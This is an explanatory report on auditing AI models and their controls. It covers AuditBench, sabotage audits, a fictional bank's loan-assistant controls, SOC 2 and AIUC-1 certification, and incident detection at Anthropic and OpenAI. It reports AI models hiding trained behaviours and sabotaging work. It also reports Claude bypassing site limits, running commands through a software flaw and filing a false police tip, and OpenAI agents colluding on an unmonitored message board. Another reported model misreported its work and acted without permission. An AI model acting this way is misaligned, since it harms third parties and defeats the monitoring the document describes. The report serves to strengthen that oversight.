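Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to confess. An investigating agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue.

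White-box tools helped mainly on the easier models. One tool, which was meant to push the tested model towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence and still not help. The agent often used the tool too few times, followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour but mistook it for an incidental quirk.

This result does not necessarily contradict the 2025 game, because the two experiments tested different things. The tools in AuditBench read or altered the models' internal activity, and none searched the training data. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the percentages probably understate what a stronger one could do. Together, the experiments suggest that deep access helps an auditor who knows how to use it and may mislead one who does not.

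Success rates like these let a reader estimate how much a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden fault. If a model has a 10% chance of a hidden fault of this kind before the audit, and the auditor's method finds such faults 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean audit lowers that chance to about 4.5%. The method with the 35.5% success rate lowers it only to 6.7%. These figures are optimistic because accidental faults may be harder to find than planted ones, and because false alarms do happen, as the sandbagging contest showed.

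People still add a good deal to the automated search. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an Anthropic researcher five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent had already produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. The researcher identified all five models correctly within two hours, while the agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. The researcher caught the other two by reading the transcripts with the worst scores, which contained plain evidence, including explicit statements of intent, that was lost in the averages. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide, so the experiment shows that this kind of audit can catch a careless saboteur, but not whether it would catch a careful one.

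Automated auditors bring another problem that human ones do not. The *ANCHOR* paper (2026), which describes a system for auditing agents, reports that when existing automated auditors have to play a malicious user, they either refuse or fail to draw out harmful behaviour, and so underestimate risk. An outside firm that builds its tests on a commercial model may run into the same refusals. If it counts each abandoned attempt as a clean trial, its 300 clean trials could include many that tested nothing.

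## How can an outsider check the safeguards and monitoring around a model?

A model can pass every test and still do harm once a company deploys it, because it is only one part of the system that customers deal with. Suppose a bank's AI assistant reads loan applications and recommends approving or refusing them. It may reason correctly from the credit record of another person with the same name. A filter that should remove applicants' nationality may miss it in a scanned payslip. The assistant's permissions may let it send a refusal letter before anyone has read the case, and the officers who should read each case may agree with whatever it recommends. If the bank keeps poor logs, or nobody is responsible for acting on complaints, these faults can last for years.

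A good safeguard may also be off. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its bioweapon classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous biology, had not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company also downgraded its February verdict. An evaluator who tested the same classifiers in Anthropic's public products during those months could have found them excellent.

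### Four ways to gather evidence

Auditors have four basic procedures for checking a control. One is inquiry, which means asking the people who run the control how it works. The bank's head of lending can explain in ten minutes how officers review refusals, which tells the auditor where to look. But managers often describe the written procedure rather than what staff do, so auditing standards do not accept inquiry alone as evidence that a control worked.

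Observation means watching the control in use, for example by sitting beside a credit officer for a morning. It covers only that morning, and the officer may act differently knowing the auditor is there, as a model may when it detects an evaluation. Inspection means examining records such as sign-offs, settings and repair tickets. It can cover a whole year, but it depends on the records being accurate and complete.

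In re-performance, the auditor independently carries out the control again. The auditor might recalculate the bank's error rates from the raw decisions, or submit an application that should trigger a filter. Re-performance usually gives the strongest evidence, but it costs the most, and the bank has to provide its data or a working copy of the system.

*AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article in the Dutch IT and auditing journal *Compact*, applies these ideas to a fictional lender. The lender's system shows refused applicants what would have changed the decision, such as a monthly income 500 euros higher. This explanation suits re-performance well because an auditor can resubmit the application with the extra 500 euros and see whether the system approves it, without access to the model's workings.

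Compact recommends combining such tests of a system's behaviour with tests of the processes around it, including data quality and human oversight. The European standard for audits under the EU's AI Act is not ready, but the article argues that auditors can start now by choosing criteria to suit each system. It follows the audit approach of KPMG, an accounting firm that would gain from the work. The argument is still reasonable for a single lender that wants to find its own faults, but it is weaker for the public, because if auditors tailor the criteria to each client, two lenders' passes may mean different things. To address this, the article recommends that auditors start from recognised frameworks and disclose how they chose the criteria.

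### Design and operation

Auditors test a control's design to see whether it would work if everyone followed it, and test its operation to see whether it did work over a period, often a year. They normally begin with design, since there is little point in reading the records of a control that could never have worked.

The White House accord's question of whether controls "operate as intended" sounds like a test of operation alone. The bank's loan assistant shows why an auditor needs both tests. The bank and its figures are illustrative.

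| Control | The bank's claim | Evidence | Sample for the test of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup error limits | Each month, staff measure how often the assistant recommends refusing qualified applicants, by sex and age band. If a group's rate exceeds 5%, they move its applications to manual processing within five working days | Monthly reports, the underlying decisions, a second team's re-examination of randomly chosen files | All 12 monthly reports |
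| Human review of refusals | A credit officer reviews every recommended refusal before the bank writes to the customer | Case files, times of opening and sign-off, copies of letters | 59 of the year's 14,000 refusals |
| Drift alerts | The risk team receives an alert within a day if weekly applicant data move more than 10% from their baseline, and investigates within a week | Alert log, investigation notes, history of the alert settings | All 52 weeks |

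**Subgroup error limits.** The bank cannot count wrong refusals from repayment records, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Instead, a second team re-examines files against the bank's written lending rules and counts applicants who meet them as qualified. The auditor accepts this definition but finds the monthly sample too small for the smallest group, which has only 40 qualified applicants in it. Two wrong refusals put that group at the 5% limit, and a third gives 7.5%. If the group's true rate were 10%, twice the limit, the monthly report would show two errors or fewer 22% of the time. Pooling three months of data would cut that chance to about 4%, but the bank would be slower to notice a sudden problem.

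To test whether the control operated effectively, the auditor recalculates all 12 reports from the raw decisions. None matches exactly, because the bank's script left out applications made in branches. In 11 of the months, the omission doesn't change the result. In March, the bank reported 9 wrong refusals among 250 qualified applicants over 65, or 3.6%. With the branch applications included, there were 17 among 300, or 5.7%, which is over the limit, and nobody moved the group to manual processing. The auditor cannot treat March as an isolated error, because the faulty script ran all year, and concludes that the control did not operate effectively.

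**Human review of refusals.** In a test copy of the system, the auditor tries to send a refusal letter without an officer's sign-off, and the system blocks it. The auditor then inspects 59 refusals, the sample size the previous section's formula gives for a tolerable rate of 5%. In one case the letter went out two days before the sign-off, during an outage when staff were sending letters by hand. One exception raises the required sample to 93, so the auditor draws 34 more refusals and finds no further exceptions.

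From these results, many auditors would conclude that officers reviewed at least 95% of refusals in time. But allowing a second draw raises the chance of wrongly passing the control. If the true failure rate were 5%, that chance would be about 5% with a single sample of 59 and about 7.5% with a second draw allowed. A stricter auditor would have drawn a sample of 93 from the start.

The sign-off times are more worrying, because officers spend a median of 40 seconds on each case. With management's agreement, the auditor slips 20 refusals with known mistakes into the officers' queue, and the officers overturn seven. The bank's claim still holds as worded, because an officer looks at nearly every refusal first. But a customer who hears that a person checks each refusal would expect that person to catch more than 35% of the mistakes. The auditor reports both results and asks the bank to restate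 its claim.

**Drift alerts.** Drift is a change over time in the applicants or in the model's behaviour, which can make last year's test results a poor guide to this year. In the test copy, the auditor cuts every applicant's income by 15%, and an alert arrives within the hour, which shows that the design works. The year's log contains four alerts, and the risk team investigated each within a week. An auditor who sampled only from that log would find no fault with the control.

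Recalculating the figures for all 52 weeks, however, shows that the data moved by more than 10% in five of them. According to the settings history, the alert was missing because an engineer had raised the threshold to 25% during an advertising campaign, to stop a stream of nuisance alerts, and put it back seven weeks later. Nobody had approved the change. The auditor concludes that the control operated for 45 weeks of the year and qualifies the report for the other seven.

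The auditor found the missing alert and the missing branch applications by going back to the data from before the control acted on it.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's steps for auditing developers

The bank's auditor can examine the assistant but probably not the company that trained the underlying model. Auditors who do examine such a company can use the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). The alliance is an industry body that writes security guidance for cloud computing. It defines a model provider as a company that develops, trains and distributes models on which others build. For each control, the guidelines state what the company must do and list steps for the auditor.

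To check the control on secure development, the auditor first interviews the people who lead model development and reads the company's policies. The auditor then obtains a full inventory of the models the company built or changed during the period, and compares it with training logs and deployment records to see whether any are missing. Comparing the inventory with training logs is the same kind of check that exposed the bank's missing alert. The auditor draws a representative sample of models only after this step, and looks for proof that each one went through adversarial testing, a privacy evaluation and a bias assessment before release.

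The auditor also confirms that filters on the model's inputs and outputs exist and cover attacks in several languages and media, that red teams attack them regularly, and that the company uses the red teams' findings. If the model can act as an agent, the auditor inspects its guardrails and compares them with the limits stated in its documentation. When an audit finds a fault, the next auditor has to verify that the company retested the model after the repair.

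The Cloud Security Alliance's audit steps are mostly inquiry and inspection, with little re-performance, and they rarely set a minimum result. The steps on input filters require a company to measure how well its filters work but don't require a particular score, so a developer whose filters stop 60% of attacks and another whose filters stop 99% could both satisfy them. The alliance tells auditors to use professional judgement, which is sensible while attacks change so quickly, but a bank that receives a clean report still won't know how good the filters are. The bank would do better to ask the developer for the measurements.

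### SOC 2, AIUC-1 and the joint certification

The alliance also tells auditors to collect any independent reports that a developer already has, starting with SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), the report that American business customers most often request from a software supplier. For this report, licensed independent accountants assess the controls over a company's information systems against criteria written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), as Umesh (2026) explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*.

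The five categories of SOC 2 criteria are security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 examination covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers their design and operation over a period. Trend Hunter's *DuploCloud Completes Its SOC 2 Type II Examination* describes a Type 2 examination of a software company. A Type 2 report also lists the auditor's tests and their results, so customers can read about any exceptions as well as the auditor's opinion.

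If the bank bought its loan assistant from a vendor, a Type 2 report would give it good evidence about who can change the system and how the vendor responds to a break-in, but little or none about whether the assistant refuses the right people. The vendor may exclude its own suppliers from the examination, possibly including the model's developer. The report also lists controls that the vendor assumes its customers will run. If these include human review of refusals and nobody at the bank reads the list, neither company does the review.

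The AICPA is revising SOC 2. Its draft of new criteria is open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). In November it also proposed changes to the rules for how a company describes its system in the report, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). The company writes this description, which sets the boundary of the examination. If the vendor describes its servers and staff but hardly mentions the assistant, the accountant will examine those rather than the assistant.

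AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, fills part of this gap. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies, audits and insures agents. According to Schellman, an accounting firm that audits against the standard, people from Anthropic founded AIUC and developed AIUC-1 with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance says the standard's subjects include security, safety, reliability, data privacy and accountability.

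AIUC-1 mainly adds testing of what the agent does. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026), certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents, and testers examine the agent's behaviour at least once a quarter. Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to audit firms, already had a SOC 2 Type 2 report and a certificate for its management system, but neither had required adversarial testing of its agents.

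In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a certification that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 for AI agents, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The two parts complement each other because an accountant can establish from a year of records that the vendor controls changes to its agent, and the quarterly tests show how the agent behaves after those changes.

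Quarterly testing is a large improvement on a yearly audit, but a vendor that replaces its model the day after a test can run the new one for three months before the next test. The scenarios are also general. They may well include an attacker who hides instructions in a document, but probably not this bank's lending rules or its applicants over 65. A bank with the joint certificate would still need to run its own tests of all three controls in the example, because each depends on the bank's staff, data and settings.

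### How quickly does anyone notice?

Every safeguard fails sometimes, so an auditor also needs to know whether the company would detect a failure. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described several unintended actions by Claude models on real systems and websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own browsing tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the government agencies whose sites were involved.

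One case became public in more detail. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms that date. The police then found the tip in the site's records, but it had gone to spam and never reached investigators.

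The spam filter that limited the harm here belonged to the website, so an auditor of Anthropic's controls should give the company no credit for it. The company deserves some credit for publishing the case, since a developer that never searches its transcripts would have nothing to disclose. For the same reason, a count of disclosed incidents is a poor measure of monitoring. More useful measures are the share of incidents the company detects, how long it takes to detect them, and how long it then takes to tell the people affected.

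**Detection rate.** Because nobody knows how many incidents there were in total, an auditor can plant some to estimate the share that the monitor catches. If the auditor adds 50 transcripts of forbidden form submissions to the log and the monitor flags 41, the estimated detection rate is 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 90%. The planted cases need to be realistic, which is hard for behaviour like Claude's in Philadelphia. Filling in a web form looks like ordinary browsing unless the monitor has information about what the task allowed.

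An outsider can also estimate how many incidents went undetected by comparing two monitors. Suppose one finds 80 real incidents, the other finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The first monitor caught 48 of the second's 60, or 80%, so its own 80 incidents are probably about 80% of a total of 100. Together the monitors found 92, which leaves about eight that both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. The estimate is too low if the monitors tend to miss the same incidents, which is likely if both are versions of one model.

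Anthropic has published a comparison of this general kind for self-assessment, in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after responding. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so the share of all misuse that self-assessment catches could be higher or lower. The paper also reports that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so no single method gives a full count.

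Even a 1% false-positive rate can also produce far more false alarms than real detections when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful. At these rates, the monitor would flag 78 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so reviewers would read nearly 130 flagged conversations for each real case. Self-assessment gives each conversation a priority score to help reviewers decide which to read first. An auditor should still check how many flagged conversations a person opened, because harmful ones can go unnoticed if nobody reads them.

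**Time to detection** runs from the incident to when someone at the company learns of it. An earlier Anthropic case shows that it can last months and that it depends heavily on searching all the records. In July 2026, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, from January.

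So detection took about seven months, and it happened because an outsider was about to look. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases of similar severity. The first search had failed mainly because it began with an incomplete list. The Cloud Security Alliance's comparison with training logs is meant to catch that fault.

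Slow detection also gives a model time to repeat an attack. In one of the four cases, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If the runs came one after another, a monitor that caught the first could have prevented the other three.

Average detection times can mislead auditors because they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet. A company with very poor monitoring can report a short average based on the few obvious incidents it noticed. Auditors can avoid this problem by planting incidents, because they know when each one happened and can count those still undetected at the end of the audit.

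A similar gap affects *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public list of cases in which agents overstepped their instructions. In 25 of them the agent also tried to deceive someone, but it never succeeded in disabling monitors or erasing the evidence from its logs. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* infers that routine monitoring could catch every case "if applied". This is encouraging for the cases listed, but an agent that had successfully erased its traces would probably not be on the list. The contractors' unfiltered conversations also show how much can depend on whether a company applies the monitoring it has.

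**Time to report.** In Philadelphia, 81 days passed between the false tip and the call to the police. To judge Anthropic's monitoring, an auditor would need to know the date staff found the tip. If they had found it on 20 September, for example, detection would have taken 64 days and reporting 17. The 64 days would point to weak monitoring and the 17 to slow decisions by people, and these problems would need quite different fixes.

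Legal deadlines often cover only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it. A developer that rarely searches its logs will miss few deadlines because it will discover few incidents. An auditor who also measures the time from incident to discovery can tell that developer apart from one that searches hard and reports promptly.

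Anthropic has since changed its controls, giving auditors new claims to test. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An auditor could test the design by staging an escape, and test the operation by checking that the classifier was on for every evaluation in the period. But as described, it would probably not have stopped the false tip, because Claude was supposed to have internet access that day.

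Anthropic responded to the false tip more bluntly, by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anyone inside the test environment can easily check this by trying to open an outside page. However, the block makes the tests less realistic, because a model that finds no live internet has one more clue that it is in a test.

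The bank can apply the same measures to its own failures. At least 17 qualified applicants over 65 received a wrong recommendation in March, and the officers who reviewed those recommendations probably confirmed most of the refusals. If the auditor finds the errors by recalculating the reports the following January, detection has taken ten months. The time to report runs until the bank writes to those applicants and offers to look at their cases again.

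## How can a company's internal safety team and board be checked?

An outside auditor found that the bank had run a faulty script for a year and had set its drift alert too high for seven weeks. A good internal team would have found both problems sooner, and a good board would have made someone fix them. The White House accord relies on both groups. They are harder to check than a filter because they make far fewer decisions. If a frontier developer releases a major model roughly every 110 days, the pace given in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, an auditor has three or four releases a year to examine. That is far too few for the sampling formulas, so the auditor has to look closely at each one.

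### What an auditor looks for in the internal team

The safety team needs a written mandate from the board that lists what the team may examine. The list should include models that only staff use, since the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing. An auditor can compare the list with the company's inventory of models and ask about any that are missing from it.

The head of the team should report to someone who does not run the products. Organisation charts can mislead, so the auditor also asks who sets that person's pay and who could dismiss them. If an executive whose launch the team might delay has those powers, a second reporting line to the board offers little protection. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) sets a stricter condition for internal audit, which must be independent of senior management. A safety team that helps design the controls can't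 meet that condition, which is one reason for a company to have internal auditors as well.

A policy that promises the safety team "full access" is weak evidence that the team has any. The auditor can pick a recent incident and watch a member of the team try to open its logs. The auditor can test the team's power to delay a release in the same way if the deployment software is supposed to block a launch without the team's sign-off. If the sign-off is only a custom, the auditor compares the sign-off and launch dates for each release and asks for a list of the times an executive overruled the team.

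Finally, the auditor checks whether the company fixed the faults that the team found. The internal audit paper includes a sample finding that a developer had deleted incident data before anyone could investigate, with a recommendation to keep flagged sessions for a period such as 90 days. A team might close this finding as soon as someone rewrites the retention policy, so an auditor would ask to see a flagged session from 80 days ago to check that the data is being kept. Some findings are dropped without a fix because a manager lowered their severity or formally accepted the risk, and the auditor needs to know who did so and why.

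### Staffing, timing and access

In their December 2025 paper, Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff an internal audit function. Employees know the company well, can follow a repair over several years, and work inside its security perimeter. But outsiders may think the company is checking its own work, and an engineer who moves into audit may end up examining controls they recently designed. An outside provider can start quickly, has established methods, and looks more independent. But it knows less about the technology, may sell the company other services, and requires the company to share sensitive material externally.

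In the third arrangement, co-sourcing, a chief audit executive inside the company owns the audit plan and brings in specialists for particular audits. Gomez and colleagues think this offers the best balance, though it requires more coordination. Companies can also switch arrangements over time. Between 2018 and 2024, the British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced audit function to a co-sourced one, and then to a largely in-house one.

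Co-sourcing lets a company keep its most sensitive material with its own auditors, while outside specialists work from answers that those auditors have validated. If the company's auditors leave something out, the specialists will reach their conclusion without it.

Other industries usually audit high-risk areas once a year. With a major AI release every 110 days, a finding about a model's safeguards could be three models out of date by the next yearly audit. Quarterly audits give more current findings, but each takes weeks and takes up the time of the engineers who run the safeguards, so Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the riskiest areas and for the months after a serious incident. An unscheduled review can give limited assurance about a new problem in six to eight weeks. Software can continuously test some controls, such as whether logging is on, but someone then has to check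 the software.

Even six weeks is longer than many decisions at a frontier developer take. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. Internal auditors will therefore seldom be able to judge whether a particular model should be released. They can more realistically check whether the people making these decisions follow the company's rules.

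The conclusions the auditors may draw depend on the information they can see. Gomez and colleagues sort this information into four types, and the security risk of sharing it generally increases from the top of the table to the bottom.

| Type | Examples | What the auditor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, safety policies | A sound audit plan, and any serious view of who is responsible |
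| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation, evaluation methods | A judgement on whether the controls are well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | A judgement on whether the controls work in practice |
| Technical | Model weights, system logs, detailed test results | Any assurance about the model, and much of the assurance about the systems around it |

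Companies have reason to be careful with the access in the last row, because someone who stole the weights could use the model without its safeguards. They can still let auditors work in a "clean room", an environment with no outside network and no way to export data, or limit session length and the number of queries. OpenAI set limits of the second kind when it gave Apollo Research access to the hidden reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini. If a company refuses technical access even on these terms, Gomez and colleagues want its internal auditors to give only limited assurance and to explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

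### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A company can also invite an outside certifier to examine how it organises its AI work. The usual standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It requires the company to define which activities its AI management system covers, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, set objectives, run internal audits, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 reference controls for subjects such as data quality, event logs and suppliers. The company writes a "statement of applicability" that explains which controls it uses and why it leaves out the others.

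An accredited certifier, whose auditors must meet competence rules, works in two stages. In the first, the auditors read the scope, policies, risk assessments and statement of applicability, and decide whether the company is ready for the second. In the second, usually on site, they interview staff and follow selected AI systems through the process. If the company's procedure requires an impact assessment before each launch, they pick several launches and ask for the assessments.

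The auditors classify each failure to meet a requirement as major or minor. The company must correct major failures before it can be certified, but for minor ones it normally needs only an acceptable plan to correct them. Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate, which lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and carry out a fuller audit before renewal.

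A certificate is decent evidence that a company has these processes and followed them in the cases the auditors sampled, but it is poor evidence about a model's behaviour because the standard sets no minimum result for any model. Suppose a vendor's hiring tool passes women at 65% of the men's rate, below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule. The vendor's procedure requires a bias test before every release, with a minimum of 60% that the vendor chose itself. The vendor tests every release, records the result and stays above that minimum. An auditor may question the minimum, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure by which to fail the tool.

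Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. In 2026 it disclosed the 11 months in which its bioweapon classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations. The certifier may have done its job well, since a sample of processes can easily miss one group of users on one route into the system. A customer who receives such a certificate should ask for its scope and the statement of applicability, because a company can certify one product or office and display the logo across its whole website.

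### People and documents

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who wants auditors to sample real use, also argues that they need access to people more than to documents. Internal checks give his argument considerable support, because a written procedure records what managers wanted to happen, while an engineer on duty can tell an auditor which alarms staff mute in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX. The company had documented procedures, but audits of its operations found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

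An auditor who follows Chiodo's advice would speak to junior staff without their managers, and separately ask several people the same open question: "When did you last think a model should not be released, and who did you tell?" If four engineers describe the same warning and the tracker of open problems does not list it, the auditor has learned of a warning they could not have found in the company's documents.

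Interviews can also be unreliable, because staff may be loyal, frightened, mistaken or waiting for their shares to gain value. Interviews may be most useful for helping the auditor learn which documents to ask for.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four outside organisations that will assess its work from a secure environment on its premises: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover discussions with employees, disputes and conflicts of interest. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). For Chiodo's purposes, it matters a good deal whether the assessors can choose whom they talk to.

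### Testing the board

At OpenAI, a Safety and Security Committee led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter has the final say on releasing new models, according to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). An auditor would want to know whether such a committee is independent, what information it receives, and whether it ever changes what the company does.

US stock exchanges do not treat directors as independent if the company employed them within the past three years. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, left OpenAI's staff in 2021, so he would pass that test. The auditor would also ask every member about shares, consulting fees, investments in suppliers, and who could remove them. Shares matter especially now because a director with a large holding could lose money by delaying a model shortly before the company goes public. Axios'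 *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing for expected initial public offerings.

Board minutes are useful to the auditor only if they are unredacted and come with the papers directors received beforehand. If directors received a 90-page safety report the evening before a meeting and spent ten minutes on it there, they probably relied on the summary.

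Bad news tends to soften as it is summarised. Suppose the bank's risk analyst writes, "We breached the error limit for applicants over 65 in March, and the monthly reports were wrong all year." The head of lending shortens this to "a reporting error, now corrected", and the board's dashboard then shows fair lending in green. Nobody has lied outright, but the directors have no reason to ask about the 17 applicants. To test for this, an auditor takes perhaps 20 serious findings in their original wording and follows each one up to the board, noting where the severity, the numbers or the whole finding was left out. The auditor starts with the original findings because any that were dropped along the way will be missing from the board's papers.

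This method can't reveal a problem that nobody inside the company knew about. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents collaborated for months through a message board that its employees did not know about, and so the committee could hardly have received a report on it. The minutes might still show whether any director had asked which agents the company was not monitoring. OpenAI later said that it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads".

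Gomez and colleagues suggest checking whether the committee affects decisions by looking for documented cases in which the company's safety framework stopped or materially changed a release. They would also look for releases that went ahead despite an unresolved objection, and compare each release with the company's numerical risk limits. A committee may have approved everything management proposed because the proposals were good, but that is hard to believe if three of them carried written objections from the safety team and the minutes record no discussion of those objections.

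In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at roughly 4% within a year and 15% within three, and stressed that these estimates were subjective. An auditor could reasonably check the committee's minutes for discussion of such figures and any decision that followed. Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". Private minutes meet that standard only after someone independent has read them and can publish a conclusion.

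### Attacking a safety case

A committee may receive a safety case before a release. An outsider reviews a safety case by looking for premises that may be false and for steps where the conclusion would not follow even if the premises were true.

Suppose a developer says that its coding agent attempted a forbidden action in one in 1,000 test sessions, and that a monitor blocks 95% of such attempts. At a million sessions a day, the developer expects about 50 attempts to get through daily, and it considers this risk acceptable because most of the attempts in testing were trivial.

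A reviewer might challenge the first premise by asking whether the agent recognised that it was being tested. The second premise depends on how the developer measured the 95%. If staff tested the monitor with crude examples, and it blocks only 60% of the attempts that an agent disguises, up to 400 attempts a day could get through. Trying different values shows the reviewer which premise the conclusion depends on most, and so where to spend time.

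The last step is faulty even if both numbers are right. Most of the attempts were trivial, but the monitor may be worst at spotting the serious ones, so the 50 it misses could be quite unlike the 950 it blocks. The developer would need evidence about the missed attempts in particular.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, shows how one premise of a safety case can improve while another gets worse. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in OpenAI's evaluations, the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope, but its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, had become a weaker basis for monitoring. A reviewer would ask how much of the safety case relied on reading that reasoning and would look for contrary evidence from elsewhere. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, the same model attempted unsanctioned attacks, which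 is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that it keeps to its limits better. Both results may be correct, since the tests differed, but a good safety case would have to explain the difference.

METR carried out this kind of review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Gomez and colleagues describe how Anthropic supplied written answers, interviews and responses to a checklist of assumptions, and METR judged where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. METR worked mainly from this material and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. A reviewer in that position can test the reasoning thoroughly but must trust many of the premises.

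### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, the Wall Street Journal reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. By cancelling the release, OpenAI gave up a model that was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks alone.

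This looks like an internal check that changed a decision, which is what an auditor hopes to find. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for it but objects that a private company should not be making the decision, given the money it can earn from having the best model. Jackson expects some people to dismiss the announcement as a way to excite investors but doubts that it was, partly because investors had been reacting badly to safety worries. The timing could still raise other suspicions, because OpenAI's developer conference and the signing of the White House accord both took place the next day.

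News reports also differ on what OpenAI decided. The Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls it a delay, while Zeff describes a cancellation. Both descriptions are partly true, because OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, as Jackson notes.

Outsiders can't test a model that never came out. To confirm that a safety check stopped it, they would need to see:

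1. **The release criteria in force before the tests.** OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. In August 2026 the company overhauled its safety controls (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the changes). Only a dated copy would show which bar the model "didn't quite meet", in Jain's words.
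2. **Results for GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor on the same tests,** with enough transcripts to grade a sample again. OpenAI had also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use. If GPT-6.1 Astra passed that one, a reviewer would want to know why it missed the problems that researchers found later.
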